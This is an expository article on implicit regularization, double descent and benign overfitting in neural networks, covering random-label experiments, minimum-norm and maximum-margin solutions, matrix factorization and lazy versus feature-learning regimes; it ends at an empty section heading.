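# Implicit regularization, double descent and benign overfitting: does added capacity pin down what a network learns?

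## What training data leave undecided

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces numbers as output, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "ship". Layers of simple units compute the outputs from the inputs. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known answers for a set of examples.

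Many networks have far more weights than they need to match every training example, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. Yet the setting that training reaches usually works on new inputs too, and larger networks often do better than smaller ones. Researchers explain this with three connected ideas: implicit regularization (training tends to reach some exact fits rather than others, even though no penalty term in its objective favors them), double descent (error on new data can fall a second time as a model grows) and benign overfitting (a model can match even the mistakes in its data and still predict new data almost as well). Some people draw the stronger conclusion from these results that extra capacity determines what a network learns.

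A model with more parameters than data points can often fit the data in many ways. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) determine the straight line y = bx + c, with b = 1 and c = 0. If we add a term to get y = ax² + bx + c, the same points require only that c = 0 and a + b = 1, so every curve of the form y = x + a(x² − x) passes through both. At x = 2 the curve's height is 2 + 2a, which is 2 if a = 0, 12 if a = 5 and −8 if a = −5. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount changes neither training prediction. Such a change is an unconstrained direction, and a network with a million more weights than its training data can determine has roughly a million of them.

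### Training, testing and capacity

Training a model requires a loss, a single number that measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. For the curve above, the usual choice is the average squared difference between predicted and correct heights. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual variant for networks, estimates these changes at each step from a small random batch of examples. A random number, the seed, sets the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs with different seeds can end at different weights even on identical data.

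The training error is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong. The test error is the same share among examples not used in training, and the generalization gap is the difference between the two errors. In the standard theory, as *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes it, training examples and new examples come independently from the same distribution, and the problem is to find the conditions under which training error is a good guide to error on new data. A model interpolates the data when it fits every training example exactly, including the noise.

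A model's capacity is the range of functions it can represent. Engineers usually raise a network's capacity by adding units to a layer (width), layers (depth) or parameters generally. A model is overparameterized when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Parameter counts are only a rough gauge of capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the family y = sin(αx) has infinite capacity by the standard measure, even though it has only one parameter, because for any number of points, there is a set of that size that can be split into two groups in every possible way by adjusting α.

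### The classical expectation

Why would anyone expect high capacity to do harm? Suppose a learner must choose from a list of N functions that someone fixed before seeing the n training examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever function the learner chooses,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where the true error is the one that test error estimates. This is a special case of a theorem that Wilson (2025) states in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. With 1,000 functions, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root comes to 0.01, so training error is a reliable guide to within one percentage point. Now take a network with 1,649,402 weights, each stored in 32 bits. The list could contain 2 to the power of 53 million functions, and the square root comes to about 19. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the inequality is true and useless.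 Finer measures of capacity replace the crude count N, but those bounds also loosen as capacity grows.

The practical counterpart is a U-shaped curve of test error against capacity. A model with too little capacity underfits, missing the pattern and making large errors on both training and new data. One with too much overfits, matching accidents of the sample and doing badly on new data. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) describe the search for a "sweet spot" between the two, and quote a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". That warning goes beyond the theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a high-capacity class lacks only a guarantee of success that holds for every possible distribution. It may still do well on the distributions that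 occur.

Evidence of a problem with the classical view of capacity had appeared by 2014. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) reports training networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with more and more units. Thirty-two units, or about 3,500 weights, were enough for zero training error on 50,000 images, so an exact fit to orderly data can take far fewer parameters than examples. Test error kept falling as the network grew further, although on the classical view extra units could only hurt once there was no training error left to reduce. In a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers set 5 percent of the labels at random to try to force overfitting, but found no significant amount.

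### The random-label experiment

The classical account could still hold if gradient descent never reaches the parameter settings that memorize the training data. These networks would then have high capacity only in theory. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "effective capacity" for the size of the set of functions that a training procedure can reach in practice. If effective capacity were small, good performance on new data would be unsurprising.

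The same team had already tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for evaluation, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "airplane". They kept everything else the same, including the architecture, optimizer and optimizer settings that had worked on the true labels. Because random labels have no connection with the images, a model can score well in training only by memorizing the labels.

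They also switched on and off the usual explicit regularizers, which practitioners add to discourage overfitting. On CIFAR-10, these were random cropping of the images (a form of data augmentation) and weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The table gives accuracies in percent. For the two fully connected networks, "on" means weight decay alone.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels, regularizers on | Test accuracy, true labels, regularizers off | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
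|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

All four networks memorized the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on new images. Training took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of random noise, and did so faster than real photographs with random labels. When the team randomized only a fraction of the labels, the fit stayed perfect and test error rose steadily with that fraction, up to the 90 percent expected from random guessing.

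On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on random labels, with no retuning. With the true labels, its test accuracy was 77.84 percent with augmentation, weight decay and dropout (which blanks out random units during training) and 59.80 percent with none of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalization. The 18-point drop without regularization is large, so the claim that it is unnecessary needs qualifying, but 59.80 percent is still far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing. Regularization also sometimes prevented memorization, as when AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

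The four networks in the table have similar numbers of weights, and with regularizers off they all fit the true training labels perfectly, yet their test accuracies range from about 50 to about 86 percent. Architecture has a large effect on test accuracy, since neither the perfect fit nor the number of weights explains this spread.

So these networks can memorize. If their effective capacity were small, they would have had high training error on the random labels. Any guarantee that depends only on the class of functions and the number of examples must also allow for the gap of about 90 points seen with random labels, so it places almost no limit on the gap with true labels. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about test performance.

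Zhang and colleagues add a theorem. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs whatever on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction is simple:

1. Reduce each input to a single number by a weighted sum, chosen so that no two inputs coincide, and put the inputs in order of that number.
2. Give each input its own unit, with a threshold just below that input's number. The first input then activates only the first unit, the second input activates the first two, and so on.
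3. Set the first unit's output weight to get the first answer right, then the second unit's to correct the second answer, and continue to the end.

For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colors, that takes 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of what the small Inception network has. With 122,352 weights, the same construction could fit all 50,000 training labels and get all 10,000 evaluation images wrong. Training on the true labels does not produce such a fit.

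Researchers disagree about how much theory this overturns. Wilson argues that it overturns none, because older bounds already handle the case. These bounds replace ln N with ln(1/P), where P is a weight assigned to each function before seeing the data, with larger weights for functions that have shorter descriptions. A network that compresses to a small file then gets a useful bound, however many other functions the architecture could represent. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels cannot compress well, because it has to contain about 166,000 bits of labels, so the square root in its bound exceeds 1. Wilson cites a bound of this type that caps the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6 percent, with at least 95 percent probability.

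Sterkenburg and colleagues are wary of such appeals to simplicity. They argue that the length of a description depends on the encoding, and that success with functions that are short in some encoding depends on a substantive assumption about the problem. Their argument is compatible with the bound, which is a theorem for any weights fixed in advance but does not explain why training on photographs should end at a compressible network.

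### Two expectations about added capacity

If many exact fits exist and training somehow ends at a good one, what should happen as the network grows?

On one view, the data determine a network's behavior less as parameters are added, because more unconstrained directions mean more ways to fit the data and more ways to differ elsewhere. This view draws support from Neyshabur and colleagues, who assert, without measuring it, that for large networks the vast majority of exact fits "would horribly overfit". Wilson believes instead that good fits vastly outnumber bad ones by volume.

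The rival view is that training finds a preferred fit more reliably as capacity grows. Belkin and colleagues reason that a larger class contains more functions that fit the data, including some that are smoother and have smaller weights than any such function in the smaller class. When they fitted ten points with a model of 40 random units and then with one of 4,000, the length of the weight vector, scaled for model size, fell from about 695 to about 159, and the larger model produced a smoother curve. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest the same for networks, so they accept the first view's premise but lean towards the second view's conclusion.

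The number of exact fits can grow while the range of fits that training reaches shrinks. Counting the fits therefore can't show whether added capacity pins down what a network learns without some account of how training selects among them. The answer matters to a dispute over whether training would produce deceptive AI systems, which depends partly on how many kinds of behavior fit the same training data and which of them training would select.

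### Three meanings of "pinned down"

"Pinned down" can mean that test error is low. Nearly all the theory and most of the experiments address this sense, which concerns only new inputs from the training distribution.

It can also mean agreement between runs, or how similar the learned functions are when a network is trained twice with different seeds. Test error only partly constrains this agreement. Two networks that are each right on 90 percent of test images must give the same answer on at least 80 percent of them, but may disagree on the rest. Networks can also agree perfectly while making the same mistakes.

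It can also mean that the data and the training method leave little room for different behavior off-distribution, on inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Low test error does not guarantee this. For example, all curves through (0, 0) and (1, 1) have zero error at x = 0 and x = 1, but they can take any value at x = 2.

Networks trained from different random seeds can all learn the same unintended behavior. Suppose every ship in a training set floats on blue water. Networks from every seed might learn to identify ships by the water, with low test error and complete agreement, and all of them would then misclassify a ship in dry dock.

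If we always choose the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, the parabola has a unique solution, a = b = ½, which predicts 3 at x = 2. If the true function is the line y = x, the correct value is 2. With a cubic term added, the same rule still gives a unique prediction, but it is 4⅔, which is further from the correct value.

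## How gradient descent chooses among exact fits in a linear model

If all three coefficients of the parabola through (0, 0) and (1, 1) start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error ends at exactly a = b = ½ and c = 0, without anyone imposing the rule that gave those values earlier. Gradient descent from zero follows the same rule in every linear model that has more weights than it needs to fit its examples, and the proof is short.

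A linear model multiplies each of p features by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the dot product w·x of the weight vector w and the feature vector x. Features can be any fixed functions of the raw input, so the parabola is a linear model with features x², x and 1. The norm |w| is the length of the weight vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The minimum-norm solution is the exact fit with the smallest norm.

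### From zero to the minimum-norm solution

Suppose there are n training examples, with inputs x₁ to xₙ and answers y₁ to yₙ, where n is smaller than p and at least one setting of the weights fits them all. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

1. The error on example i is eᵢ = w·xᵢ − yᵢ, and the gradient of the loss is e₁x₁ + … + eₙxₙ. Each update subtracts a small multiple of this gradient, so it changes the weights only by adding or subtracting amounts of the training inputs.
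2. If the weights start at zero, they are therefore a combination of the training inputs at every later step.
3. An unconstrained direction v has v·xᵢ = 0 for every i. It is perpendicular to all the training inputs and hence to every update, and the weights never move along it.
4. The loss is bowl-shaped, with no false minima, so descent with small enough steps brings the training error to zero. Call the final weights w*.
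5. Let w′ be any other exact fit. It makes the same training predictions as w*, so the difference v = w′ − w* is an unconstrained direction. Since w* is a combination of training inputs, it is perpendicular to v, and Pythagoras' theorem gives |w′|² = |w*|² + |v|². Every other exact fit is longer than w*.

Belkin gives a version of this proof in *Fit without fear* (2021), a survey of models that fit their data exactly. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, point out that the proof also covers stochastic gradient descent, because the gradient from a random batch is still a combination of training inputs. It also covers the usual forms of momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one. So if training starts at zero and reaches an exact fit, the step size, the batch size and the order of the examples don't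 affect which solution it finds.

### A worked example

If the only training example has features (1, 2) and answer 5, the exact fits are all the weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, such as (5, 0), (1, 2) and (3, 1). They lie on a line in the direction (2, −1), which the example leaves unconstrained.

Gradient descent starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1. The first prediction is 0 and the error is −5, so the update adds 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2) and the weights become (0.5, 1), which gives a prediction of 2.5. The next update takes the weights to (0.75, 1.5) and the prediction to 3.75. The error halves at every step and the weights approach (1, 2), which has norm √5, or about 2.236.

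If gradient descent starts at (2, −1) instead, the first prediction is still 2 − 2 = 0, so every update is the same as before. The weights end at (2, −1) + (1, 2) = (3, 1). They fit the training example just as well, but on the new input (1, 0) they predict 3, while the weights from the run starting at zero predict 1. Gunasekar and colleagues state the general result that gradient descent converges to the exact fit closest to its starting point. When the starting point is zero, that fit is the minimum-norm solution.

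### More features, smaller norm

Suppose the training example has a third feature, with value 1. The minimum-norm solution is again a multiple of the input, which is now (1, 2, 1), and scaling it by 5/6 gives the required output of 5. The weights are about (0.83, 1.67, 0.83), and their norm is 2.041, down from 2.236 with two features.

Adding features can never raise the minimum norm among exact fits, because the larger model can reproduce any exact fit of the smaller one by putting zero weight on the new features. This nested-class argument holds for any measure of size or roughness, not just the norm, and is the basis of Belkin's explanation of why larger models can predict better.

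In some families of models, added capacity largely determines the learned function. One example is the random Fourier feature model, in which each feature is a wave with a randomly drawn direction and frequency. As the number of waves grows, the minimum-norm solution approaches a single limiting function, the smoothest exact fit under a particular measure of smoothness. Two large models with different random waves therefore learn nearly the same function. Belkin and colleagues caution that the limiting function may lie outside every finite model, so a larger model only approximates it more closely.

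A smaller norm does not always mean better predictions. Belkin's explanation assumes that the norm is the right thing to minimize for the problem. That assumption fails in the earlier example of the line y = x, where adding a squared term and then a cubic term lowers the minimum norm from 1 to 0.71 and then to 0.58 but makes the prediction at x = 2 worse each time.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch on real data. They computed minimum-norm solutions for the MNIST digits by solving a linear system with one equation per training example, and got a test error of 1.2 percent with no preprocessing. When they first passed the images through a wavelet transform, which picks out local edges and textures, the test error fell to 0.6 percent, but the norm rose from about 220 to about 390. The norm is therefore a poor guide to test error across models with different features. This does not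 contradict the nested-class argument, because the transform replaced the features rather than just adding to them.

### What remains of the starting weights

The nested-class argument concerns the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent reaches only if it starts from zero or another linear combination of the training inputs. Networks usually start from random weights. In a linear model, training never changes the part of the starting vector that lies in directions that the training data don't constrain. Its effect on new predictions is easy to calculate.

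Suppose each starting weight is an independent random number with mean zero and variance c/p. Dividing by p is a common choice that keeps the size of the initial predictions steady as the model grows. Let new inputs have uncorrelated features with mean zero and variance one, so that their squared length averages p, or one unit for each of p perpendicular directions. If no training input is a combination of the others, the data fix n of these directions and leave p − n unconstrained. The starting weights then add, on average over new inputs,

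(c/p) × (p − n) = c(1 − n/p)

to the variance of a prediction from run to run.

With 100 examples, the added variance is zero at 100 features, 0.5c at 200, 0.9c at 1,000 and 0.99c at 10,000. Before training, the variance is c at every model size. Training removes a fraction n/p of it, which shrinks as the model grows. If each weight's starting variance were instead fixed at s² for all model sizes, the added variance would be s²(p − n), which grows without limit as p increases.

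For a given c, more capacity therefore makes separately trained linear models agree less. Starting near zero, with c = 0.0001, keeps the run-to-run standard deviation below 0.01 at any number of features. This agreement comes from the starting point and would be just as good in a small model.

Runs can also agree on a prediction that the training data do not support. In the two-feature example, the new input (2, −1) lies entirely in the unconstrained direction. Every run from zero predicts 0 for it, while a run from starting weights (2, −1) predicts 5. The training example contains no information about this input, so the shared prediction of 0 reflects only the starting weights.

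We cannot simply apply the remedy to networks. Gunasekar and colleagues note that when a model's weights are products of two layers' weights, the gradient vanishes at zero, so training cannot start there. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) also warns that in nonlinear models, the early steps of training may move the weights in directions that are unconstrained near the final fit.

### Classification and the maximum margin

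Classifiers usually train on a different loss. Let the labels y be +1 or −1, and let the predicted class be the sign of w·x. The logistic loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−u)), where u = y(w·x) is positive if the classification is correct. This loss gets closer to zero as u grows but never reaches it. Once the weights classify every training example correctly, scaling them up always reduces the loss, so no finite weights are best and gradient descent lengthens them forever. The predicted classes depend only on the direction of the weights.

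The data are linearly separable if some weight vector classifies all the training examples correctly. Its boundary is then the set of inputs with w·x = 0, and its margin is the distance from this boundary to the nearest training example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on any separable data, from any starting point and with small enough steps, the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin separator. After t steps the weights are

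w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every training example. For almost all datasets the remainder stays within a fixed bound.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. When u is large, an example contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−u). If one example has u = 10 and another, twice as far from the boundary, has u = 20, the nearer one contributes about 22,000 times as much per unit of input length. As the weights grow, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary, and the direction of the weights becomes a combination of those examples alone, with non-negative coefficients. This condition characterizes the maximum-margin separator.

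The starting point stops mattering because its effect on the direction of the weight vector shrinks toward zero. As with squared loss, updates are combinations of training inputs, so the part of the starting weights in the unconstrained directions never changes. But the rest of the vector now grows without limit, so the fixed part makes up an ever smaller share of the whole.

This can take a very long time. Suppose the only training example is (1, 2), with the label +1, and the step size is 0.1. If the weights start at zero, they are always g × (1, 2), where g grows during training, so the new input (1, −1) gets the score −g and the class −1. If the weights start at (2, −1), the score is 3 − g, so the class is +1 until g passes 3. That takes about 6.5 million steps, by which point the loss on the training example is about 0.0000003. If training stops earlier, the two starting points give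 classifiers that are both right on the training data but disagree on (1, −1).

Soudry and colleagues show that this slow convergence is general. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls only as 1/ln t. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Meanwhile, the test error can keep falling while the test loss rises, because larger weights make the model more confident in its remaining mistakes. The researchers saw this in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, whose validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent between epochs 50 and 4,000 while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

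The logarithmic rate applies to ordinary step sizes. Dohmatob (2020), in *Implicit bias of any algorithm*, reports that Ji and Telgarsky proved a 1/t rate for gradient descent with aggressive step sizes. He also proves a bound that applies to any training method. If a classifier has margin γ and the best possible classifier has margin γ*, their unit-length weight vectors are at most 2√((γ* − γ)/γ*) apart. A classifier within 1 percent of the best margin is therefore within 0.2 of the best direction, or about 11 degrees. Any two runs that get this close to the best margin must end up with similar directions, whatever their starting points.

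With enough features, classification and regression can have the same solution. If all the training examples are equally close to the boundary, the shortest vector w with y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every example has y(w·x) = 1 on every example, so it is also the minimum-norm fit to the labels +1 and −1. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, prove that the two solutions coincide with high probability for data from two overlapping clusters, under conditions on how far apart the clusters are and how the features vary. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, those conditions include having at least some constant times n² features.

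### Smallest by which measure?

The minimum-norm solution depends on the units of the features. Suppose the first feature in the two-feature example is a length, and we record it in millimeters instead of centimeters. The training input changes from (1, 2) to (10, 2). The model can still represent the same functions, but gradient descent from zero now predicts 4.81 instead of 1 for the input that used to be (1, 0). A feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to fit the data, so the minimum-norm solution relies on it more.

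Changing how the weights enter the model has a similar effect. If we write each weight as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and run gradient descent on u₁ and u₂, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its current size as well as to its feature. The second weight therefore outgrows the first exponentially and accounts for nearly all of the fit. The optimizer also affects which exact fit is reached. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest gradient at each step. AdaGrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients, which here makes the two weights move equally.

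The table gives the results for the single training example (1, 2) with answer 5. All the weights are in the original units and fit the example exactly, up to rounding.

| Procedure | Final weights | What is smallest among exact fits | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | w₁² + w₂² | 1 |
| Gradient descent from (2, −1) | (3, 1) | distance from (2, −1) | 3 |
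| Gradient descent from zero, first feature in millimeters | (4.81, 0.10) | w₁²/100 + w₂² | 4.81 |
| Very small gradient steps on u₁ and u₂, both from 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | approximately w₁ + w₂ | 0.02 |
| Coordinate descent from (0, 0) | (0, 2.5) | sum of absolute weights | 0 |
| AdaGrad from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | largest absolute weight | 1.67 |

With more examples, Gunasekar and colleagues show that the description stays exact for mirror descent, but not for every method. Mirror descent is a generalization of gradient descent in which the user picks the measure of distance between weight settings. From any starting point, it reaches the exact fit closest to that point by the chosen measure. Coordinate descent does not always reach the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, and the solution that AdaGrad reaches generally depends on the starting point and the step size. They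 also discuss weight matrices that are the product of two other matrices, which amounts to a two-layer network without nonlinear units. In that case, gradient descent on squared loss from very small starting values tends towards matrices with a small sum of singular values, which often have low rank.

In classification, too, the solution depends on the optimizer and on how the inputs are represented. In a small two-dimensional test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's steps, separated the training data but had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million passes through the data. Adding a constant feature, the standard way to let the boundary miss the origin, also changes which separator gradient descent approaches, because the weight on that feature counts towards the norm.

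Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore object to appeals to low norm, as they do to appeals to short descriptions, because the choice of parameterization is itself one of the learner's assumptions about the problem.

The optimizer can also measurably change the predictions of practical networks. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast stock volatility, using different optimizers but the same starting weights and data order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the predictions from two optimizers were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those from repeated runs of either one, although the networks' error sizes differed by less than 0.7 percent.

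## What is known about implicit regularization in neural networks

The minimum-norm proof for linear models relies on every update being a combination of fixed training inputs. This condition doesn't hold in a network with two or more layers, because the gradient for one layer depends on the current weights of the others. Researchers first studied the simplest model with this complication.

### Matrix factorization

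Suppose a table W records people's film ratings, with most entries missing. If every entry were a separate weight, gradient descent from zero would fit the known ratings and leave the missing ones at zero. Matrix factorization, the two-layer linear network mentioned earlier, instead writes W as a product UV of two matrices and trains the entries of U and V. Each entry of W shares weights with the rest of its row and column, so fitting the known ratings also changes the missing ones.

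Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each a column multiplied by a row, and the strength of each pattern is a singular value. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) conjectured that gradient descent with small enough steps and starting values reaches the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, and proved this in a special case. If the conjecture holds, factorization follows the minimum-norm rule with a different norm. Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019) questioned the conjecture in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*. When few entries were known, their factorizations reached matrices of lower rank but larger nuclear norm than the conjecture predicts, and adding layers strengthened the tendency toward low rank.

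The way singular values grow explains this tendency. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, set out the standard equation for a simplified case in which the inputs are uncorrelated and the layers start out equal in size and aligned with the target's patterns. With L layers, each singular value θ of the product approaches its target λ according to

dθ/dt = L θ^(2 − 2/L) (λ − θ).

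With one layer, the power of θ is zero and all patterns make the same fractional progress. With two layers, growth is also proportional to θ, so strong patterns become much larger than weak ones when all start small. If the targets are 4 and 1 and both values start at 0.001, the weaker pattern has reached 2.4 percent of its target when the stronger one reaches 99 percent. A third layer raises the power of θ from 1 to 4/3, which slows the growth of small values even more. The learned matrix therefore has nearly rank one at first, then nearly rank two. When entries are missing, training can fit the known ones before weaker patterns have grown.

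Hidden width, the number of columns of U, has no such effect. Suppose the layers start balanced, meaning that UᵀU = VVᵀ. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, preserves this balance, and the product then changes at the rate

dW/dt = −(WWᵀ)^½ G − G (WᵀW)^½,

where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W. The hidden width does not appear in the equation. A wider factorization that starts from the same product follows the same path to the same fit.

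### A case where every norm grows without limit

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, give a counterexample using a two-by-two matrix. The known entries are 1 at top right, 1 at bottom left and 0 at bottom right, and the top left entry x is missing. In every exact fit, the product of the two singular values is 1 and their sum, the nuclear norm, is √(x² + 4). The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, where it is 2. Both singular values are then 1, so the matrix is not close to rank one. At x = 100 the singular values are about 100 and 0.01, and the matrix is close to rank one.

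If the missing entry of UV is x and the known entries are currently p, q and r, the determinant is xr − pq. Every exact fit has p = q = 1 and r = 0, so its determinant is −1. From a balanced start, each singular value of UV changes at a rate proportional to its size, so it cannot reach zero in finite time and the determinant cannot change sign. About half of random starts have a positive determinant. From those starts, xr stays larger than pq, so |x| has to grow without limit as training brings p and q towards 1 and r towards 0. Once each known entry is within 0.01 of its target, |x| is at least 98 and the smaller singular value is below 0.01.

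As training continues, every norm of the matrix grows without limit and the rank approaches one, even though exact fits with small norms exist. The rule "training picks the exact fit with the smallest norm" therefore fails here, whichever norm we choose. The prediction for the missing entry also never settles, so its value depends on when training stops.

### Margins in networks

One theorem about classification covers nonlinear networks of any depth. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. Networks of ReLUs, which are units that output zero when their total input is negative, are homogeneous if they have no bias terms (constants added inside the units), and L is then the number of layers. A homogeneous network's predicted classes depend only on the direction of its weight vector, as in a linear classifier.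 Its normalized margin is the smallest value of label times output over the training examples, divided by the length of the weight vector to the power L.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, assume that the loss has an exponential tail and that training at some point makes it low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, the loss goes to zero and the weights grow without bound. Any direction the weights approach is a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the norm of the weights while keeping label times output at least 1 on every training example.

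A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. In a linear model, only the separator with the largest margin does. A network can have many stationary points, some with much smaller margins than others, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent does not reach the one with the largest margin. Their theorem holds at any width and does not suggest that wider networks do better.

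Convergence to the limit that the theorem describes is also slow, and a practical training run stops long before reaching it. In the paper's experiments, a convolutional network trained on MNIST at a constant learning rate had a normalized margin of only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012 over the same number of passes.

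Width does play a role in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020), which treats an infinitely wide two-layer network as a distribution over neurons. Maximizing the margin is a convex problem in terms of this distribution, though in terms of individual weights it can have many points where training can get stuck. If the initial neurons point in every direction and training converges, the limit has the largest possible margin relative to the variation norm. A function's variation norm is roughly the smallest total weight on unit-length neurons needed to represent it, so it resembles a sum of absolute weights.

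In this setting, infinite width removes the bad stationary points, but nobody has proved that training converges. The full proof covers squared ReLU units but not ordinary ones, and the theorem does not give the width or training time required. The best margin also does not always determine one function. For a linear model with a single training example (1, 1) and answer 1, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) define different functions but all have the same sum.

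*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that networks of ordinary width can reach the maximum margin when the data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that each example x is paired with −x under the opposite label. The networks use leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero. If the starting weights are small enough, a network with m units converges to the maximum-margin linear classifier with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)). Early in training, each unit turns towards the average of label times input or towards the opposite direction, and the whole network then behaves like one with two units. The proof fails only if all the units turn the same way. With 11 units the guaranteed probability is 99.9 percent, and adding more does not change the classifier.

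Without the symmetry, three extra points can spoil this result for any linearly separable dataset. Let w* be the direction of the best linear separator:

1. Put one new example very far out along w*, with label +1. It dominates the average and pulls the units towards w* early in training.
2. Put two more examples far out on either side, at right angles to w* and only just on the positive side of the boundary, also with label +1. A straight boundary now passes very close to both, and a bent one could have a larger margin.

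Lyu and colleagues prove that training from small balanced weights still ends at a straight boundary, with a suboptimal margin, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m), so this outcome becomes more certain as the width m grows. The straight boundary may even be desirable, since it is the best linear separator of the original data and classifies all three added points correctly.

### Lazy and feature-learning training

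These last theorems need small starting weights. The reason is that the size of the starting weights can decide which kind of solution training reaches, as a small model shows. Take the training example (1, 2) with answer 5 again, but write each weight as a difference of squares, w = u² − v², with u and v both starting at c. The model predicts zero at the start whatever c is. Gradient flow then gives these exact fits:

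| Starting value c | Final weights | Largest change in any u | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.5 percent | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 56 percent | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 158-fold | 0.02 |

At c = 10, the parameters move so little that the model is nearly linear in u and v over that distance, so it reaches the minimum-norm solution. This is called lazy training. In a network, the fixed features are the sensitivities of the output to each weight at the start of training, and together they define a function called the neural tangent kernel. At c = 0.01, the parameters change greatly, and training concentrates on the more useful feature. The corresponding regime in a network is called feature learning, where the hidden units change direction.

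Chizat and Bach compared the two biases in a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units. Training only the output layer keeps the features fixed and leads to a maximum-margin classifier under a kernel norm, which resembles a sum of squares. On two-dimensional data, this produced smooth boundaries, while training both layers produced boundaries made of straight pieces. When they added input coordinates unrelated to the classes, training both layers gave lower test error than training only the output layer. This is consistent with their bound for this case, in which adding irrelevant coordinates does not worsen the exponent.

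One training run can show both biases. With a large starting variance and a small step size, their network first approached the maximum-margin classifier for its tangent kernel and only later moved to the one for the variation norm. Width alone therefore does not determine the bias. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) point out in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* that the regime depends on how the outputs and starting weights scale with width. Some choices make a network lazier as it widens, while others preserve feature learning at infinite width.

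### Wide networks with few distinct neurons

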